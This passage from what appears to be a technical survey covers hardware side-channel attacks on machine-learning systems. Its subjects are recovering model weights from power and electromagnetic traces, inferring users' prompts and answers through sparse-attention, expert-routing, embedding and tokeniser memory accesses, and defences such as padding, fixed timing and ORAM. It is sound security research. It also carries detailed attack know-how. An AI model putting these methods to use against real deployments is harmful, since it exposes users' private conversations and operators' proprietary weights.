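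These attacks targeted ordinary GPU cores. Modern networks mostly use tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one instruction. In *Kraken* (March 2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extended the attack to tensor cores on the Orin Nano. The tensor-core instruction in their test multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at once. They added up the predicted bit flips for all 16 results, which in the simple model above reduces the number of traces needed by a factor of 16.

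An attack with a probe directly over the chip recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. Combining several moments when the chip used the same weight reduced the number further, to just over 10,000 for one weight. The attack still relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero.

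*Kraken* also reports a test with the antenna one metre from the chip, behind glass. The target was Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, running on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in a group and wanted the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. They used two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and tested one weight in each of three matrices. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

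The researchers describe the distant attack as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical, but it shows that information about individual weights can reach an antenna outside the computer. A company that adapts an open-weight model with LoRA may have relatively few private weights, so an attacker who improved the method would not have to recover the whole model.

Identifying the phases of execution was much easier with the same type of equipment. The recordings clearly showed one burst of activity for each token the model produced, so an observer could count tokens without learning any weights. Larger batches also took longer, but not in proportion to their size.

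### Prompts, outputs and images

Power draw can also reveal users' input data. In 2018, Lingxiao Wei and colleagues recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from the power draw of a small accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. The accelerator processed only a few pixels at a time, so it drew less power over plain background than where the image changed. However, each power reading from a modern GPU combines the effects of far more pixels.

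In October 2026, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* described a related attack on Llama 3.2 1B. The model ran on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, so the results don't directly apply to accelerators. The researchers put a probe under the circuit board and recorded signals during the final calculation for each token, when the model scores every word in its vocabulary. They trained a neural network to recognise the word from the recording, without trying to recover each value separately.

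The network identified the right one of 50 medical and privacy-related words 97.2% of the time, after training on about 1,700 recordings of each. Another version of the attack, tested on words it hadn't seen in training, never ranked the correct token in its top five guesses but ranked it in the top 100 in 67% of cases. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so this narrows the possibilities considerably, and the other guesses may reveal the subject.

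The researchers also tried to reconstruct the user's prompt, and the reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. Each prompt only asked the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, and the attacker measured the model as it produced that keyword. The test therefore gives little idea of how well the attack would recover a long medical question. The researchers also had two advantages that a real attacker would not, because they fixed the CPU's speed and used an electrical signal from the board to mark the start of each calculation.

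### Power from a whole chip or rack

Close probes work partly because they measure some parts of the chip more strongly than others. A clamp on a GPU's power cables measures the entire chip, and the power supply smooths out fast changes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that almost all the signal was below about 20 kHz.

The formula for parallel work gives a rough estimate of how this affects correlation analysis. Suppose a GPU performs 250,000 multiply-accumulate operations per cycle at 1.8 GHz, about the scale of an H100. A reading averaged over 50 microseconds covers 90,000 cycles, or about 22.5 billion operations. If 32 of them use the target weight, the attacker needs about 11 billion traces. At 100 traces per second, collecting them would take more than three years, even with perfect timing, no other noise and known inputs throughout. The attack is possible in principle, but a close probe would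 be a far better choice.

Each power reading from a rack may cover one or more complete passes through the model. A dense model then uses every weight equally often, so $N/k$ is the number of weights. Recovering 70 billion weights would take about 1.1 trillion readings, or more than 3,500 years at ten readings per second. The attacker would also have to know every prompt and predict intermediate results in every layer. Rack power is therefore useful for phase reading but not for recovering individual weights.

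The power draw of a whole GPU may reveal something about the data as a whole. Bhalachandra and colleagues measured the power of an entire A100 and found large differences between matrices of the same size. An observer might be able to tell that a job is processing unusually uniform data, such as blank images, without recovering any single value.

### Power from supersteps

These results support part of the 2022 judgement that a superstep's power and duration reveal little on the Graphcore chip. So many tiles work at once that it would be hard to isolate a single weight from the chip's total power. During training, the weights also change at every update, so an attacker can't collect millions of traces of the same weights. The training data is encrypted until it reaches the chip, so the attacker doesn't know the inputs needed to make predictions.

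The judgement seems too optimistic about architecture. ModelSpy recovered most layer settings from only about 1,000 readings per network, and the Graphcore chip's regular supersteps might make its phases easier to separate than a GPU's. But ModelSpy relies heavily on signals from external memory, whereas the Graphcore chip keeps its working data in the tiles. Only measurements on the chip could show which effect is stronger.

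Inference is also more exposed than training because the weights stay fixed and a person with an ordinary account can submit as many known inputs as the service allows. If that person could also place a probe over the chip, it might pick up signals from a few tiles rather than the whole chip. The 2022 threat model does not cover such a probe, but the chip's fixed instruction timing could help an attacker who used one. Horvath and colleagues had to spend a day or more aligning their Jetson recordings because the GPU's timing varied, and recordings from a chip with steadier timing would need less alignment.

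## Workloads whose memory accesses or timing depend on the data

Engineers often speed up a model by skipping work that would barely change the result. The model may ignore most of the earlier text, use only some of its weights or stop before the last layer. What it skips usually depends on the input, so two prompts of the same length can produce different traces. The argument for dense training therefore does not apply, and an observer who already knows the job's shape can still learn about its content.

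### Sparse attention

In ordinary attention, a language model compares each new token with every earlier one, which is slow for long texts. Sparse attention uses only the earlier tokens that seem most important, for example the top 10%. Some systems choose these tokens using the model's internal activations, others score whole blocks of tokens, and others use a small trained predictor.

In *SPARLEAK* (September 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues used this selection to infer what a user had asked and what the model had answered. Their attacker runs an ordinary program on the same GPU as the victim, a service that puts the same public system prompt before every question. The prompt's keys and values stay in the same place in the KV cache from one request to the next. A question about asthma makes the model use different parts of the prompt from a question about obesity, so the attacker tries to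 find out which parts the model used.

The attacker can at best tell which pages of GPU memory the victim used. Each page holds the keys and values of several tokens, so the attacker can't see individual tokens. The attacker's method differs between the two phases of inference.

During prefill, the GPU processes the whole question in parallel, so the attacker measures the model's total use of each page. Beforehand, the attacker finds small blocks of their own data that compete with each page for space in the GPU's main cache. During the attack, they load these blocks and then count how many the victim's reads have pushed out. A higher count means the model used the page more heavily.

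During decode, the model makes a new selection for each output token. The attacker now uses the GPU's cache of address translations. For each page of the system prompt, they choose a page of their own whose translation competes for the same cache space. They load these translations, wait about one decode step, and then time a read from each of their pages. A slow read suggests the victim used the matching prompt page. This gives a yes-or-no reading for each page at each step, and a majority vote over neighbouring readings removes some errors.

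The attacker then estimates which tokens the model used within each page. In prefill, a few popular tokens usually account for most of the accesses to a heavily used page, while accesses to a lightly used page are spread more evenly among its tokens. In decode, an active page with many active neighbours usually contains several selected tokens. Small neural networks turn these estimates into guesses about the question and the answer.

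Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA L20, using medical, financial and legal questions. On average, the attack correctly inferred 90.9% of the facts it looked for in the questions, such as an illness or an age group, and 87.3% of the tokens in the answers. For Llama 3 8B with block scoring, the attack picked the right illness out of 60 in 88.4% of tests when it estimated individual tokens, compared with 66.5% when it used only the page measurements. For the same model, it identified one of eight blood types 99.8% of the time when selection used a trained predictor, but 55.2% of the time when selection was based on activations.

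These results depend on several conditions that favour the attacker:

- The GPU isn't partitioned, so the attacker and the victim share its main cache and its translations.
- The attacker knows the system prompt, and its cached data stays in place between requests.
- The attacker has profiled the system with about 5,000 questions and 2,000 to 3,000 answers per model, which took 14 to 21 hours in total.

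The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, because profiling the victim's service with chosen questions worked almost as well. But the test questions were probably easier than real ones. Chen and colleagues generated the medical questions from templates, and the attacker chose answer tokens from a fixed list collected during profiling. A server that processes several requests together would also mix their selections, since they would all share the same system prompt.

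Adding noise to the selection makes the attack less successful but greatly reduces answer quality. When Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the selected tokens with random ones, the attack's average success against Llama 3 8B on financial questions fell from 90.1% to 72.7%, and the model's score for answer quality fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

### How many tokens share a page

Page size limits how much detail the attacker can see. Chen and colleagues put one token's keys and values in one layer at 10 to 30 KB, and a GPU page at 64 KB to 2 MB. Some current models store less. The 80-layer model in the earlier KV cache example and Llama 3 8B both need only 4 KB per token per layer.

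| Cache data per token and layer | Tokens in a 64 KB page | Tokens in a 2 MB page |
|---|---|---|
| 30 KB | About 2 | About 70 |
| 10 KB | About 6 | About 200 |
| 4 KB | 16 | 512 |

Suppose each decode step selects 10% of the prompt's tokens at random. The probability that the model doesn't use a page containing $m$ tokens is

$$0.9^m$$

The chance that a page goes unused is 53% if it holds six tokens and 19% if it holds 16, but less than 0.1% if it holds 70. With 2 MB pages, the model would use nearly every page at nearly every step, so observing only whether each page was used would reveal almost nothing. Real selections tend to cluster, which leaves more pages unused, but large pages still hide most of the detail. In Llama 3 8B, a 2,000-token system prompt takes up about 8 MB per layer, which fills 125 of the small pages but only four of the large ones.

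Chen and colleagues tested their token estimates with 5 to 20 tokens per page, a range that is realistic for 64 KB pages but not for 2 MB pages. At 20 tokens per page, accuracy on the medical questions fell to 57% without the estimates and stayed much higher with them. The attack would probably be much less accurate on a system that uses 2 MB pages for its cache.

### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into separate blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and chooses six per layer for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so one layer's choice could carry up to 26 bits of information. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 requires only 17 bits. Real choices are less varied and so carry less than the maximum, but the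 model makes 26 of them for every token.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied what a mixture-of-experts model's choice of experts reveals. During prefill, the model groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so an observer can learn how many tokens each expert processed but not which ones. Prompts about the common cold differed significantly from prompts about haemophilia in their use of 353 of the 1,664 experts. Prompts about liver cancer differed from prompts about colon cancer in their use of 85. During decode, an observer can try to identify the exact set of experts used for each token.

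Ding and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiling tool on an NVIDIA A6000 to count the tokens each expert processed. This worked because the number of threads an expert uses is proportional to its number of tokens. To identify the experts used for a single output token, they cleared the GPU's cache of address translations, let the model produce a token, and timed a read from each expert's weights. A fast read meant the model had probably just used that expert.

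Each entry in this cache covered 32 MB, and neighbouring experts shared entries. When the model used experts 60, 62 and 63, for example, the attacker wrongly included 61. The error rate from such mistakes was 3.4%. In attacks on complete systems, Ding and colleagues inferred patients' private details with 99.8% success and reconstructed the model's responses with 92.8% success.

An entry that covers 32 MB would be far too coarse for the attack on sparse attention, because that is four times the size of a whole layer's system prompt in the Llama example. The coarseness matters less for experts because they are large.

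The attack on experts has stricter access requirements, though. The attacker needs permission to use the profiling tool that provides the token counts, and has to share the model's library with the victim. Separate cloud tenants wouldn't normally have this access, but the earlier attack based on memory barriers detected differences in expert routing without it.

A busy server also makes it harder to identify the experts for one user's token. If 32 users' tokens each chose six of 64 experts independently, about 96% of the experts in a layer would be active at every step. The observer would have to measure how many tokens each expert processed, and even those counts would be totals for all the users.

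Training has the same weakness, since a mixture-of-experts model also routes training examples. A large minibatch averages out many individual routing choices. But engineers often place experts on different GPUs, so the amount of traffic on each link between GPUs may also depend on the training text.

### Embedding tables

Even a dense language model's memory accesses depend on the text, because it begins by fetching each input token's row from an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, each row has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 KB in 16-bit format, the size of two ordinary pages of host memory. Someone who could see only which pages the model read could therefore usually identify the token, or narrow it down to two neighbours in the table.

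*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that exploit data-dependent memory accesses. Adiletta and Sunar recovered tokens and parts of API keys (secret codes that programs use to identify themselves) from an embedding table in memory shared by the CPU and GPU. Gao and colleagues observed lookups on the CPU through memory pages shared by the attacker and victim. The first attack needs a non-default memory setting, and the second works only if the CPU does the lookup. Neither applies when the whole model is in the GPU's own memory, which is the common case.

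The embedding lookup is also an exception to the argument that dense training hides its data. Training a language model requires fetching the embedding rows for the tokens in each minibatch. An observer who could see the addresses of those rows could reconstruct the training text, even if every later layer did identical work for all texts of the same length. Keeping the table on the chip would hide the addresses from anyone watching external memory, but the table for Llama 3 8B is about 1.05 GB in 16-bit format, more than the 900 MB of on-chip memory in the Graphcore GC200.

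### Early exit

Some networks can stop after an intermediate layer if the prediction there is already confident enough. Easy inputs then take less time than hard ones. A programmer might try to hide the difference by making the program wait after an early exit, so that every input takes the same time.

Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues showed in *GATEBLEED* that adding waiting instructions isn't enough to hide an early exit on Intel CPUs with Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a small accelerator built into each CPU core. AMX saves power by shutting down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if AMX has just been active, but up to 20,000 if it has been idle long enough. The waiting instructions don't use AMX, so it begins to shut down after an early exit even though the program is still running. An attacker on the same core can estimate how long AMX has been idle by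 timing one AMX multiplication of their own.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested a six-layer digit-recognition network that could stop after its second layer. The attack detected early exits with 99.72% accuracy, despite the added waiting time.

One attack used AMX to identify which of two experts a small language model had chosen. The experts had different numbers of layers, so one kept AMX busy for longer. The attack was always right when the experts differed by at least eight layers, but it was right only 46% of the time when they differed by two, which is no better than guessing.

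This attack can also reveal whether a sentence was in the training set. The language model tended to send training sentences to the smaller expert, and Kalyanapu and colleagues could determine membership with 81% accuracy. They had deliberately given the experts different depths and trained the model on only 784 sentences. They describe the result as an upper bound for their set-up, so it isn't a good estimate for large commercial models.

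### Multiplying by zero

AMX also multiplies faster when the numbers include zeros. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 54,005 cycles for 1,000 multiplications with no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero and 38,747 when all of them were. They suspect that the hardware skips some of the work for zeros.

They used this difference to find out which of a network's weights were zero. A non-zero input takes longer to process than a zero input only if the corresponding weight is also non-zero. The attacker sends a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, then the opposite pattern, and compares the times. If the difference is large enough, the slower pattern probably has more non-zero inputs where the weights are non-zero. After many rounds, the attacker counts how often each input was zero or non-zero in the slower patterns. The two counts should be about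 equal where the weight is zero, and the non-zero count should be higher where it isn't.

Dizani and colleagues correctly classified only 60% of the 64 weights in a single-layer network after five minutes, but all of them after 50 minutes. At 50 minutes per 64 weights, a million weights would take about a year and a half. The attack also reveals less about each weight than the earlier attack on zero-skipping memory writes, which recovered ratios between weights.

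The same hardware behaviour could leak inputs as well as weights, because ReLU layers produce many zeros whose positions depend on the input. Hunt and colleagues suspected a similar effect on their AMD GPU.

### Recurrent state

Some newer language models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates after each token. Because the state doesn't grow and the model doesn't need to select parts of it, reading it can take the same memory accesses for every conversation. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) therefore measured power rather than memory addresses.

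Fu and colleagues programmed a small chip to perform part of a model's calculation with the state. The order and timing of the operations were the same for every input. The conversations belonged to fictional people, each with a private condition and a secret word. They used the chip's power draw to infer the condition correctly for 51 of 64 people and the word for 49. Guessing would get about 16 of each right.

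The power draw also depended on other numbers that came from the private conversation, so Fu and colleagues repeated the test with those numbers fixed. They still recovered 51 conditions and 42 words, compared with 18 and 15 when they replaced the private state with a public one, so the state itself leaks through power even when the schedule is constant. But the chip ran at only 10 MHz and did one multiplication at a time, and they averaged many repetitions. A GPU's parallel work would hide these differences much better.

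Fu and colleagues' GPU experiment relied on expert routing. Granite-4.0-H-Tiny has both a recurrent state and experts, and the private state affects which experts the model chooses for later public text. They processed one private session together with 15 identical public ones. The public sessions all used the same experts, so any additional experts had to come from the private session. In one set of tests, the public sessions alone required 1,920 expert operations, and including a private session added 209 to 465.

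The extra operations lengthened the job, which an attacker could detect by watching when the GPU's power draw changed. The attacker used an ordinary account that could read the power of the whole A100, even though the victim ran in a separate MIG partition. Fu and colleagues used the timings to estimate the ages of 60 synthetic authors. The average error was 7.78 years when only the recurrent state was private and 9.64 years with ordinary complete sessions. Always guessing the median age gave an error of 11.33 years.

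That modest improvement took over five minutes of measurement per author. In the test with ordinary sessions, the attacker was also allowed to add public text to the victim's session, which few services would permit, but not to read the private text or the replies.

Reading the recurrent state directly reveals far more than measuring the GPU's power. In another model, Fu and colleagues read 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers and identified a private condition for 84% to 89% of people, compared with 25% by guessing. Some of this information remained after 24 turns of unrelated public conversation. A server that moves recurrent state to host memory therefore needs to protect it as carefully as the prompt.

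### Turning text into tokens and back

The CPU usually converts a prompt into tokens before the accelerator receives anything. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, does this with a hash table, which divides the vocabulary into many short lists. It calculates which list a piece of text belongs to and searches that list for a match, so the place where the search stops reveals the token.

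Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (*TDXRay*) followed these searches from a malicious host while llama.cpp ran in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The host can't read the machine's memory, but it can temporarily block access to individual pages. When the program tries to use a blocked page, the processor alerts the host, which unblocks the page and lets the program continue. Timing measurements on the CPU's cache then narrow the location of the access to 64 bytes.

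The attacker must first locate the vocabulary in memory, which took about six hours of sending prompts and watching the page accesses. After that, the attacker can recover a prompt from a single observation. Hornetz and colleagues tested 500 questions on each of two models, assuming that the attacker had already located the vocabulary.

| Model | Average similarity to the original prompt | Prompts recovered exactly |
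|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.5% | 287 of 500 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 94.2% | 316 of 500 |

When the prompts contained fictional personal details, the attack recovered complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases for Llama and 93.6% for Gemma. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights, so a private model retrained from a public one would usually be vulnerable too.

The tests ran the entire model on the CPU, but moving it to a GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because tokenisation would normally stay on the CPU. This is a serious problem for confidential GPUs, which rely on a CPU TEE such as TDX. The host might see only an encrypted 16 KB copy on the PCIe bus and still recover the whole prompt from tokenisation beforehand. Hornetz and colleagues also tested a data-oblivious lookup, whose accesses don't depend on the text. It took 53 to 369 times as long per token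 as an ordinary lookup, but still only microseconds.

Converting output tokens back to text also leaks information. After the model chooses a token, the CPU looks up its text in another table. Weiss and colleagues observed these lookups from an ordinary program running on the same physical CPU core as the victim. Their program detected when the victim called the lookup code, then measured activity in the 64 sections of the core's smallest data cache.

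Thousands of tokens share each section, so a single measurement identified the right token less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues sorted the measurements into 64 groups, which gives at most six bits of information about each token, and trained a language model to find text that fits the sequence of groups. This works because most sequences of words don't form sensible sentences, so context resolves much of the ambiguity.

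For conversational and medical text, the attack's reported success rate on full responses was 57% to 93%, depending on the model and the set-up. Another language model judged whether the meaning matched, and it sometimes accepted poor matches, such as a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" in place of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. In a live test on OpenClaw, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a user's computer, the attack succeeded on 30.1% of the opening segments, compared with 61.6% in the matching controlled test.

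The attacker can prepare with as few as 250 requests to the victim's model, which took about six minutes. This preparation stops working when the victim's program restarts, because the table moves to a different place in memory.

### Which workloads depend on content

The table sorts common workloads by which parts of their traces depend on content when the inputs have the same size. A step is one training update, one image or one output token, except in the last two rows, where it is one lookup. "Little" means that timing may still depend slightly on content because of power limits and multiplications by zero.

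| Workload | Do memory accesses depend on content? | Does time per step? | Does the number of steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense image training for a fixed number of epochs | No | Little | No |
| Dense image training that stops at a loss threshold | No | Little | Yes |
| Dense language-model training for a fixed number of steps | Only in embedding lookups | Little | No |
| Mixture-of-experts training for a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, if some experts get more tokens than others | No |
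| Dense image classification | No | Little | No |
| Image classification with early exit | Yes | Yes, unless the program adds waiting time | No |
| Dense language-model inference | Only in embedding lookups | Little | Yes, through output length |
| Recurrent language-model inference without experts | Only in embedding lookups | Little | Yes, through output length |
| Language-model inference with sparse attention | Yes | Little, if the number of selected tokens is fixed | Yes, through output length |
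| Mixture-of-experts inference | Yes | Yes, when several tokens run together | Yes, through output length |
| Image classification on hardware that skips zeros | Yes, if the hardware leaves zeros out of memory traffic | Yes | No |
| Tokenisation on the host | Yes | Yes, through the length of each search | Yes |
| Detokenisation on the host | Yes | Little | Yes, through output length |

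## Padding, traffic shaping and separation of tenants

Developers can prevent some content leaks by turning off the optimisation that causes them, such as sparse attention. But this slows the model down, and it doesn't hide the length of an answer or the shape of the model. Other countermeasures change what an observer can measure, such as the size, timing or address of each transfer, or stop tenants from sharing hardware.

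### Fixed sizes

Padding adds dummy data so that different secrets have the same size. Suppose a language model's answers have between 1 and 1,024 tokens, and the server extends each answer to the next power of two. An observer can then distinguish only 11 lengths (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024) instead of 1,024. The worst case is an answer of 513 tokens, which needs 511 dummy tokens, an overhead of 99.6%.

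Other rules trade off overhead and secrecy differently. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) introduces Padmé, which rounds each length up to a number with only a few significant binary digits. For example, it pads 129 to 144, which is 10010000 in binary. The table compares five rules, assuming that all 1,024 original lengths are equally likely.

| Padding rule | Possible lengths | Information in the length | Worst-case overhead | Extra tokens overall |
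|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0% | 0% |
| Padmé | 76 | 5.7 bits | 11.6% | 2% |
| Multiples of 64 | 16 | 4 bits | 6,300% | 6% |
| Powers of two | 11 | 2 bits | 99.6% | 33% |
| Always 1,024 | 1 | 0 bits | 102,300% | 100% |

Even two bits of leaked information about length can be enough to reveal a refusal. If a refusal has 40 tokens and a typical answer has 400, padding to powers of two produces lengths of 64 and 512, which are just as easy to tell apart. To hide refusals, the server has to pad them to the same length as ordinary answers.

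Padding network messages with dummy text hides the answer's length from someone watching the connection, but the GPU still stops work when the real answer ends, and a co-located tenant or the host may notice. Hiding the length from them requires the GPU to run dummy decode steps too. The last column of the table then represents extra computation as well as extra bytes.

Padding a minibatch often adds little data. In the CIFAR-10 example, the last minibatch of each epoch had 16 images instead of 64. Adding 48 dummy images, which the program ignores when it computes gradients, increases the data by less than 0.1%. An observer then learns only that the training set has between 49,985 and 50,048 images. Hiding how much data each of two hospitals supplied takes more padding. If one has 1,200 records and the other 300, padding the smaller set to 1,200 increases the total by 60%.

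Padding small PCIe transfers adds little time. On the confidential B200 that Asad and Grunseid tested, a 64 KB copy took about 3 microseconds longer than a 4 KB copy, so a server could send every prompt of up to 16,384 tokens as a 64 KB block. This would hide the prompt's length on the bus, but prefill time would still reveal it unless the GPU also processed the padding tokens. A job can also pad its use of host memory, which Song and colleagues tested as a defence against a tenant on another GPU.

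### Why random noise averages out

Random padding fails if the attacker can measure the same secret many times, though it seems to add less overhead than padding everything to a fixed size. Suppose a transfer always needs 1,000 packets, and the software adds between 0 and 99 dummy packets at random. A single reading leaves 100 possible sizes. Over many runs, the average approaches 1,049.5, and an attacker who knows how the software chooses the noise can subtract its average of 49.5. The smallest reading is even easier to use, because after 500 runs there is a 99% chance that at least one had no dummy packets.

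A fixed padding rule doesn't have this weakness, because every run gives the same padded size.

The attacker may also be able to tell dummy traffic from real traffic. Shrivastava and Sarangi examined a defence that added 784 dummy writes to a layer's 1,568 real ones. The next layer never read the dummy data, so an observer could ignore it. Another defence, DNNCloak, did read its dummy data back, but the contents of those addresses never changed, which an observer could see even though the data was encrypted.

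Noise is more useful when the attacker gets only one chance, as with a single private conversation. Even then, one answer can produce hundreds of network packets, and a classifier can combine them. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their attack on encrypted network traffic:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random-length text in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
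| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

They chose a model on which these defences worked unusually poorly. For most of the other models, grouping at least five tokens per message removed most of the risk. They also thought that adding random-length text, as OpenAI and Microsoft now do, probably made current attacks impractical. A score of 92.9% seems high for an impractical attack, but an attacker looking for a rare topic among thousands of conversations needs a very low false-alarm rate.

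### Fixed timing

Padding hides how much data a job sends but not when. Telekine, which Hunt and colleagues built in 2020, hides both from a cloud provider. It moves the application and most of the GPU's software from the cloud to the customer's computer, which sends encrypted commands over the network to a cloud GPU. The provider's software only relays the commands.

Telekine reduces all the application's GPU requests to kernel launches and copies. In the machine-learning tests, it sent 512 launch commands every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. It split larger copies, and when it had nothing to send, it sent dummy commands and data.

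The GPU can't signal that a result is ready, because the timing of the signal would reveal how long the computation took. Telekine instead copies the result buffer to the customer at every scheduled slot. Each result has a tag, and the customer's computer discards copies until one arrives with the right tag.

Training works well on this schedule because the next minibatch can arrive while the GPU is still working on the current one. A minibatch of 64 images for ResNet50 is about 9.2 MB and takes ten slots, or 0.3 seconds, to send, while a training step took about 0.45 seconds without Telekine. Across three image-recognition networks, training took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected local GPU. Most of the increase came from running the GPU over a network and encrypting the commands, and the fixed schedule added only three to six percentage points.

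The delay is much more noticeable for a single inference request, which has to wait for its slots. Over a simulated network with a 10-millisecond round trip, classifying one image took 248 to 273 milliseconds with Telekine and 20 to 29 milliseconds without it. Requests containing 256 images took only about 20% longer with Telekine.

With Telekine, the provider can still see how long the whole job takes, unless the customer chooses to disguise it. The provider could also tell machine learning from graph processing, because the two used different schedules in the tests. Hunt and colleagues exclude power and other physical signals and assume that no other tenant is using the GPU.

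The design also needs a GPU that accepts dummy launches, takes commands at a fixed rate and doesn't alert the host when a kernel finishes. Hunt and colleagues used ordinary AMD GPUs and imitated the missing security features in software. They chose AMD because its software was open. Adding the same scheduling to NVIDIA's closed CUDA software would probably require NVIDIA's help.

*SGX-LKL* (2019) describes a similar defence for jobs that run in CPU TEEs. It sends network traffic between trusted machines at a constant rate, filling gaps with dummy packets. Training with TensorFlow took 21% longer, including the overhead of the system's other protections.

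A language-model service can use a more limited form of fixed timing to protect its users from one another. Many services keep the KV cache of earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way. The first token then arrives sooner, so a remote user who tries different prompts can find out what someone else has asked. *Mirage* (2026) presents a defence that delays every token of a fast reply by the same amount, because delaying only the first would let later tokens pile up and arrive in a burst.

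The defence holds fast replies until the 97th percentile of slow reply times. If it held them only until the average slow reply time, any reply that arrived later would be identifiable as slow. The defence delays only what the user receives and doesn't change the GPU's schedule, so it offers no protection from the host or from a tenant on the same GPU.

### Hidden addresses

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which part of memory a job reads by making every access look random. Padding and fixed schedules don't hide this. In the simplest version, which *Obelix* (2025) calls linear ORAM, the program reads all the data and discards everything except the block it needs. Llama 3 8B's embedding table is 1.05 GB, so reading all of it from host memory would take about 19 milliseconds at a B300's PCIe speed. One pass can serve a whole minibatch, so this delay might be acceptable in training, but repeating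 it at every decode step would slow inference considerably.

Path ORAM avoids reading everything by storing the data in a tree. Take a tree with a root, two middle nodes and four leaves. Leaves 1 and 2 are on the left, and leaves 3 and 4 are on the right. Each node holds two encrypted blocks, some of which are dummies. A private table called the position map assigns every block to a leaf, and the block is always somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. Suppose the program wants block C, which the position map assigns to leaf 3:

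1. The chip reads all six blocks on the path to leaf 3, which takes in the root, the right middle node and the leaf.
2. It keeps C and assigns it to a new random leaf, say leaf 1.
3. It re-encrypts the blocks and writes the path back. C can now go only in the root, the one node that the paths to leaves 1 and 3 share.
4. If the root is full, C stays in a small private store called the stash until a later access makes room for it.

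The next time the program requests C, the chip reads the path to leaf 1. An observer sees two random paths and can't tell that both accesses were for the same block.

Reading one block in this example requires six reads and six writes. With $L$ leaves and $Z$ blocks per node, each access moves

$$2Z(\log_2 L + 1)$$

blocks. Doubling the number of leaves adds one level to the tree, so a tree with 1,024 leaves and two blocks per node moves 44 blocks per access. According to *Exploring Differential Obliviousness* (2019), the best general-purpose schemes have this kind of logarithmic cost, and Larsen and Nielsen proved that such schemes can't do better.

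The position map adds further memory accesses. *Palermo* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 16 GB memory whose position map takes up 2 GB, far too much to keep on the chip, so the chip has to store the map in a second, smaller ORAM, whose own map goes in a third. One ordinary access then becomes 576 accesses on average with Path ORAM, or 470 with a later version called Ring ORAM. At 470 to one, GPU memory that normally delivers 3,160 GB/s would deliver about 7 GB/s of useful data. Reading the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model would then take more than two seconds per token.

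Ye and colleagues found that Ring ORAM used less than 30% of the available memory bandwidth, because many of its steps had to wait for earlier ones. Their design overlaps these steps and was 2.8 times as fast in simulation, but it is still far slower than unprotected memory. Larger blocks would also help, because with 64 KB blocks instead of 64-byte ones, the position map for 16 GB would take only about 2 MB and could stay on the chip.

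ORAM still reveals the number of accesses, as *TENNOR* (2026) points out, and that number can depend on the input if the accelerator skips zeros. Ye and colleagues' design acts only when data isn't in the cache, so it wouldn't hide accesses from a tenant who shares the cache.

ORAM makes more sense for the few steps whose memory addresses depend on content than for dense layers. *OTRO* (2026) applies ORAM to tokenisation, the step in which a malicious host recovered whole prompts.

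### Cheaper protection for layer shapes

Some earlier defences for neural-network accelerators tried to hide layer sizes without the overhead of ORAM by adding zeros to widen layers, or by splitting and merging layers. *SparseLock* criticises these methods for adding a lot of computation while still letting an observer see the chip read back what it has just written. The methods also leave the number of non-zero values unchanged, and the HuffDuff attack uses that number.

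Shrivastava and Sarangi's design, NeuroPlug, compresses each layer's data and packs it into bins of equal size, 60 KB in their tests. The chip reads and writes whole bins in a set order and spends the same time on each one. If a layer's true volume is $X$, an observer sees

$$Y = CX + N$$

where $C$ is the fraction left after compression and $N$ is dummy data. Even an attacker who works out $N$ doesn't know $C$. Compression shrank the data in the networks they studied by a factor of between 1.5 and 40, so 400,000 bytes of compressed data could have been anything from 600,000 bytes to 16 million.

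Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate that an attacker would have to consider about $10^{26}$ candidate structures for AlexNet, compared with the 24 that Hua and colleagues found for an unprotected accelerator. Compression also reduces memory traffic, which leaves room for the dummy data. In simulation, DNNCloak was about 15% slower than NeuroPlug.

But the compressed size depends on the data's values, so the amount of traffic may reveal something about the input. NeuroPlug protects the architecture, but a service that mainly needs to protect its users' data might be better off without compression.

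### Changed memory layout

In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan try to make stolen weights useless instead of hiding a job's activity. Their attacker can record unencrypted PCIe traffic or copy the contents of GPU memory, but doesn't control the server's software. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order, each in one continuous stretch of memory, which helps such an attacker.

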